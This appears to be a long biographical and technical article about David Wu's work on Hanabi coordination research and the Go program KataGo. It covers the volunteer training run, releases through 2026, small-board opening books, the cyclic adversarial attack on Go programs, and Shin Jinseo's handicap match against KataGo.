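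In Hanabi, the hint "this card is green" may also mean "play it now", but only if both players know that convention. *Off-Belief Learning* avoids such conventions by training a program to interpret its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it infers from this hint only that the card is green. The program still expects its partner to play sensibly in future, so it learns to give useful hints. In theory, independent training runs then reach the same strategy. Without conventions, the program averaged 20.92 points when playing with itself. Further rounds of training can add conventions step by step, with each round interpreting past moves as if the previous round's program had made them.

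*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) started from people's conventions instead. Hu, Wu and colleagues trained a model to imitate human players, using about 235,000 online Hanabi games, and used human-regularized search to extend it to players of different strengths. They then trained a partner for these simulated players, again with a penalty for unusual moves. During play, search helped the partner avoid serious mistakes in situations its training had not covered.

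In the first experiment, 56 volunteers of varying skill each played one game with this program, one with a simpler program and one with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which partner was which. The simpler program had learned to play with a model that simply imitated people, with no penalty for unusual moves. The volunteers averaged 17.2 points with the new program, 16.7 with the simpler one and 14.5 with the human experts. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the new program's lead over the experts is suggestive and the difference between the programs is negligible. Expert volunteers scored higher with a human expert (23.1) than with the new program (19.3), probably because human experts share well-known conventions.

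The simpler program had averaged 23.2 points with its simulated partner, 6.5 more than with the volunteers. Beginners among the volunteers account for part of the difference, but the simulation did not predict it. A high score with a copy or a simulated partner shows that the two programs play well together, while games with people also test whether the simulation represented people accurately.

In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both programs and knew which one they had. The new program averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, compared with 21.2 over 111 for the simpler one, and had more perfect games (32 percent against 23 percent). Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The cost of recruiting people kept the team from testing which of the method's three parts mattered. A later benchmark, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination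 Challenge* (2025), makes testing cheaper by using simulated partners based on human games, though it acknowledges that only direct play with people can fully validate them.

### Other papers from these years

dblp lists five more papers that Wu co-authored. *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* and *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* appeared at conferences in 2022, and *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* and *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* in 2023. The fifth, *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, was a preprint in 2023 and a conference paper in 2024, according to ML Anthology's *Wu, David J*. The dblp list omits Cicero, the most widely published project of his time at FAIR.

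## KataGo in public use, and Wu's present role

Wu kept developing KataGo in his spare time while he worked at FAIR. His third training run ended in June 2020. On November 28 of that year, a new run started from the third run's final networks, this time with volunteers' computers generating the games, and it is still going six years later.

### The volunteer run

To take part, a volunteer creates an account on KataGo's training site and installs either KataGo itself or KaTrain, a Go program with a graphical interface that can run the same client. The client downloads a network from the server, uses it to play games against itself, and uploads the games. The project trains new networks on the games from all volunteers and puts them on the server for clients to download. Some clients also play rating games between different networks, which are used to check whether the training is working and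 not as training data.

The ratings come from games in which the networks use equal numbers of playouts, usually several hundred a move, because volunteers' hardware varies too much for a fair comparison by time. This favours large, slow networks. The site estimates that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that leads by 200 points but runs at half the speed may be no stronger on the same computer. The ratings may also be slightly inflated, since KataGo's networks play only each other.

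Three stored copies of the site from 2026 show how the run has grown:

| | April | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors since 2020 | 1,385 | 1,413 | 1,520 |
| Training games since 2020 | 93.4 million | 95.3 million | 106.3 million |
| Networks since 2020 | 941 | 944 | 958 |
| Contributors in the past week | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Training games in the past week | 314,152 | 132,971 | 407,608 |

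The total is more than 40 times the 2.5 million games of Wu's first serious run in 2019. A tenth of it has been added since July.

The public training run has a long list of contributors, but its speed in any given month depends on a handful of them. Five accounts have generated about a third of all training data. In the April week, a single volunteer, congxinzhisong, played 60 percent of the games, and that account's reduced activity explains four-fifths of the drop between the April and July weeks. Another volunteer, daoge, has generated roughly 40 percent or more of the data since July.

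People donate computing power to KataGo partly because it is useful to them. An interviewee told the game designer Frank Lantz in 2026 that earlier programs had estimated only the chance of winning, while KataGo also estimated the score in points, which players could learn from. Players became attached to it, and some began to contribute.

Wu told Go Magic that maintaining KataGo takes him an hour or two most weeks, and five or ten hours when he is working on a new feature. While setting up the distributed system, he sometimes worked 30 or 40 hours a week on KataGo for a few weeks at a time, "on top of a full-time job". He was not entirely sure which of his achievements with KataGo made him proudest, but he chose the distributed system over any of the training methods. He liked that people thought it worthwhile to donate their computing power. His main regret was that he could rarely test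 alternatives, because he usually had only enough computing power for one run.

### Releases from 2021 to 2026

Much of the early work after the run began went into the search. A 2021 version played about 75 Elo points more strongly with the same networks, according to release notes collected under KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!*. Version 1.11.0, released in March 2022, replaced the search tree with a graph. In a tree, the program searches separate copies of a position that can be reached by playing the same moves in different orders, while a graph merges those copies. Because of the *ko* rule, identical boards can have different legal moves, so the program has to check the history before merging them. The gain ranged from nothing to nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware and thinking time.

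KataGo 1.12.0, released in January 2023, introduced a new network design. The first network of this design, which Wu's project had trained for a tournament in 2022, was about as strong as the largest networks of the public run and faster on many machines. The release notes credit several outside developers with ideas and testing, and one of them, inbae, with starting the rewrite of the training code. A larger network of the same family followed in May 2024.

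In July 2024, KataGo gained a network trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and historical periods, much like the imitation models in Wu's FAIR papers. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page suggests using it to estimate a player's rank or to sort mistakes in a teaching program. A student may have little to gain from reviewing a move that even somewhat stronger players would probably miss. According to KataGo's notes, a later bugfix release included settings that combine this network with search to play very strongly while keeping some human style.

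Outsiders have also trained networks that rival the official ones. The public run keeps its learning rate high, but in late 2024 some competitive users privately trained a version at much lower rates. When they released it in April 2025, it was probably as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger, although *Extra Networks* warns that it might miss later corrections of particular misjudgements. A contributor called Friday9i spent months on a network for boards larger than 19×19. It almost always beats the official networks on boards more than 30 points wide, where the official networks' play stops making sense.

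The largest outside contribution came in the spring of 2026. The developer hzyhhzy, with support from the company ZhiziGo, first released a network trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. In April, hzyhhzy released a much larger network, together with the extra data used to train it. KataGo's site soon listed this network for self-play, so volunteers were generating games with a network the project had not trained. Wu made similar changes to KataGo's code in version 1.16.5, released in May. It added the optimizer Muon, which according to the release notes "trains a lot faster" than KataGo's earlier optimizers, and experimental support for training transformers.

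Transformers are the network design behind large language models. In a transformer Go network, every point on the board can draw directly on information from every other point, which KataGo's older networks could not do even with global pooling. Version 1.17.0, the first official release to support transformers, came out on July 29, 2026. The public run began switching to them on August 25, after version 1.18 had made them faster, and dropped older clients on September 15. Problems in training were probably still holding the transformers back in September, according to that month's update on the site, but by November a transformer was the run's highest-rated network. The latest release, 1.18.2, dates from August 30.

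AI Sensei, a site that analyses players' games, switched to the strongest transformer within about a week of the July release. It kept the same number of playouts and reported significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, crediting "David Wu and the other KataGo contributors".

### Opening books for small boards

In 2021, Wu used KataGo to explore how Go should be played on 7×7 and 8×8 boards. This work produced opening books, which are large, browsable trees of positions with KataGo's evaluation of each. People have tried to work out the 7×7 game since at least the 1990s, and KataGo confirmed many of their lines. It also found a surprising move, several turns into one variation, that gains Black a point under Japanese rules.

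Like the forced playouts of 2019, KataGo's book builder makes the search examine moves it would otherwise neglect, but it does so by banning the moves the search prefers. It selects a position, bans every move already in the book there, and searches for the best remaining move. It then adds that move to the book, bans it too, and runs a quicker search to estimate whether any other move is worth exploring. For 7×7, the two searches took about 15,000 and 7,500 playouts.

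This was not enough for 9×9, a size that people play. After a few months of attempts in early 2023, too many evaluations were still doubtful. Wu then took a network from the main run and trained it further on 9×9 alone for about three months. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, three personal GPUs generated the games, which started from diverse positions, including ones that the main networks had misjudged. Three GPUs were enough because the network already played well and small boards need less computation. Games are shorter, each evaluation takes less computation, and the same number of playouts searches further ahead. However, the new network lost its ability to play on other board sizes. The first 9×9 books appeared in October 2023.

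Each book uses the *komi* that appears to make the game a draw with best play:

| Board | Komi, area scoring | Komi, Japanese scoring | Stability of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 9 | 8 | Main lines barely changed as the book grew 50-fold |
| 8×8 | 10 | 9 | Several early variations changed value |
| 9×9 | 7 | 6 | Uncertain from the second move |

KataGo's 7×7 and 9×9 books are not proofs. A proof that 7×7 Go is a draw at a given komi would have to show that each player has an adequate answer to everything the other might try, and follow every such line to the end of the game. The books omit most moves because KataGo rates them as bad, and they rely on the program's estimates where their lines stop. At a fair komi, every position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, so its exact value is 100, 0 or 50 percent. An evaluation of 70 percent means that the result is unresolved,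 and the 9×9 books contain many such evaluations. Wu told Go Magic that, as far as he knew, the largest board with a rigorous solution was 5×5 or perhaps 5×6.

The stability of the 7×7 lines is still good evidence that they are right, since further search had many chances to overturn them. The February 2026 expansion of the 9×9 books, which made them about 70 percent larger, was a comparable test. According to the announcement, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings previously considered draws stayed draws, and no major line preferred with confidence in the old book turned out to be wrong. Many deeper positions changed, some from a win to a loss. But the same program built both versions, so both could contain the same errors from its network.

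### The cyclic attack

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other outside researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their first successful method tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, so that it lost under the strict scoring rules in use. The program played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

Their second method, the cyclic attack, exposed a real error in how KataGo evaluates Go positions. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo evaluates the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other strong programs, so the cause was not specific to Wu's code.

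Wu told Go Magic that the network learns rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. A group normally lives if it has two eyes, which are empty points inside it that the opponent can't fill. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. Players usually judge this from the four points diagonal to the eye, and if the opponent holds two of them, the eye is probably false. In a loop, the stones on either side of such an eye are also connected around the rest of the loop, so two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. People find it confusing too, but usually understand it after a few examples. Loops are so rare in self-play that the network mostly extrapolates from groups without them.

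From December 2022, Wu had a small share of KataGo's training games start from positions with such loops. By his account, this corrected the vast majority of the known errors. He had used the same method for the Igo Hatsuyoron problem and would use it again for 9×9.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the remedy in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), along with repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a switch to a transformer network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new variations on the loop. The transformer, which the team had trained to just below superhuman strength, was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so KataGo's own switch to transformers in 2026 can't be assumed to have removed the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) does provide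 some evidence that network design matters, as it found that a network combining transformer and convolutional layers handled circular groups better.

Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. Whether a loop survives can depend on its size, the number of empty points next to each group, the eyes inside each group, *ko* fights, and sometimes a third or fourth group nearby. There are too many combinations for hand-made examples to cover more than the common ones, and an attacker needs only one that the training missed.

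### The match against Shin Jinseo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in every game. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap.

Shin received a large handicap against KataGo. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, put it at about 17 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, reported that he started with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning. Shin also had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

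Shin lost the first game badly. He had hoped to win all three, but now thought even one win would be hard. In the second, on July 19, he chose a long, complicated corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. At one point he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. Two days later he won the decider by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to 권 (2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). That game had no major fight in the middle. He won 250 million won, including playing fees, and a car.

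An estimate of 99 percent assumes that both sides play equally well from then on. Shin lost one game from that position and feared losing another, as one would expect if KataGo was much stronger. The match gives little evidence about whether two stones is exactly the right handicap, since a player with even chances in each game wins at least two of three half the time. But it suggests that the gap between KataGo at 20 seconds a move and the best human is nearer two stones than four or five. Accounts of Shin's wins describe him protecting a lead and don't mention a cyclic attack. KataGo's first official release with transformers came eight days after the final game.

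### Wu's present role

Wu's work on KataGo is well documented up to 2026, but it takes him only an hour or two in a normal week. His current employer is harder to establish.

Wu's latest recorded affiliation is Meta, listed in his dblp entry as of 2024, though such entries can stay unchanged after someone leaves. Eric Jang called him "David Wu from Jane Street" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, but Jang was describing KataGo as it was in 2020, so the remark is not evidence that Wu has returned to the firm.

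In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said, "These days I mostly maintain KataGo and have moved on to other things". He was answering a question about whether he still played Go for fun, so he may not have been talking about his job. The interview may also have taken place earlier than its publication date. Wu had already finished the 9×9 book of October 2023, and the interviewer thought, though he wasn't sure, that the late-2022 research on the cyclic attack had come out "a year or two ago", which suggests late 2023 or 2024. Wu didn't name an employer in the interview, and KataGo's pages don't name one either. Meta is his last documented employer, but the 2024 entry is too old to show that he still works there.
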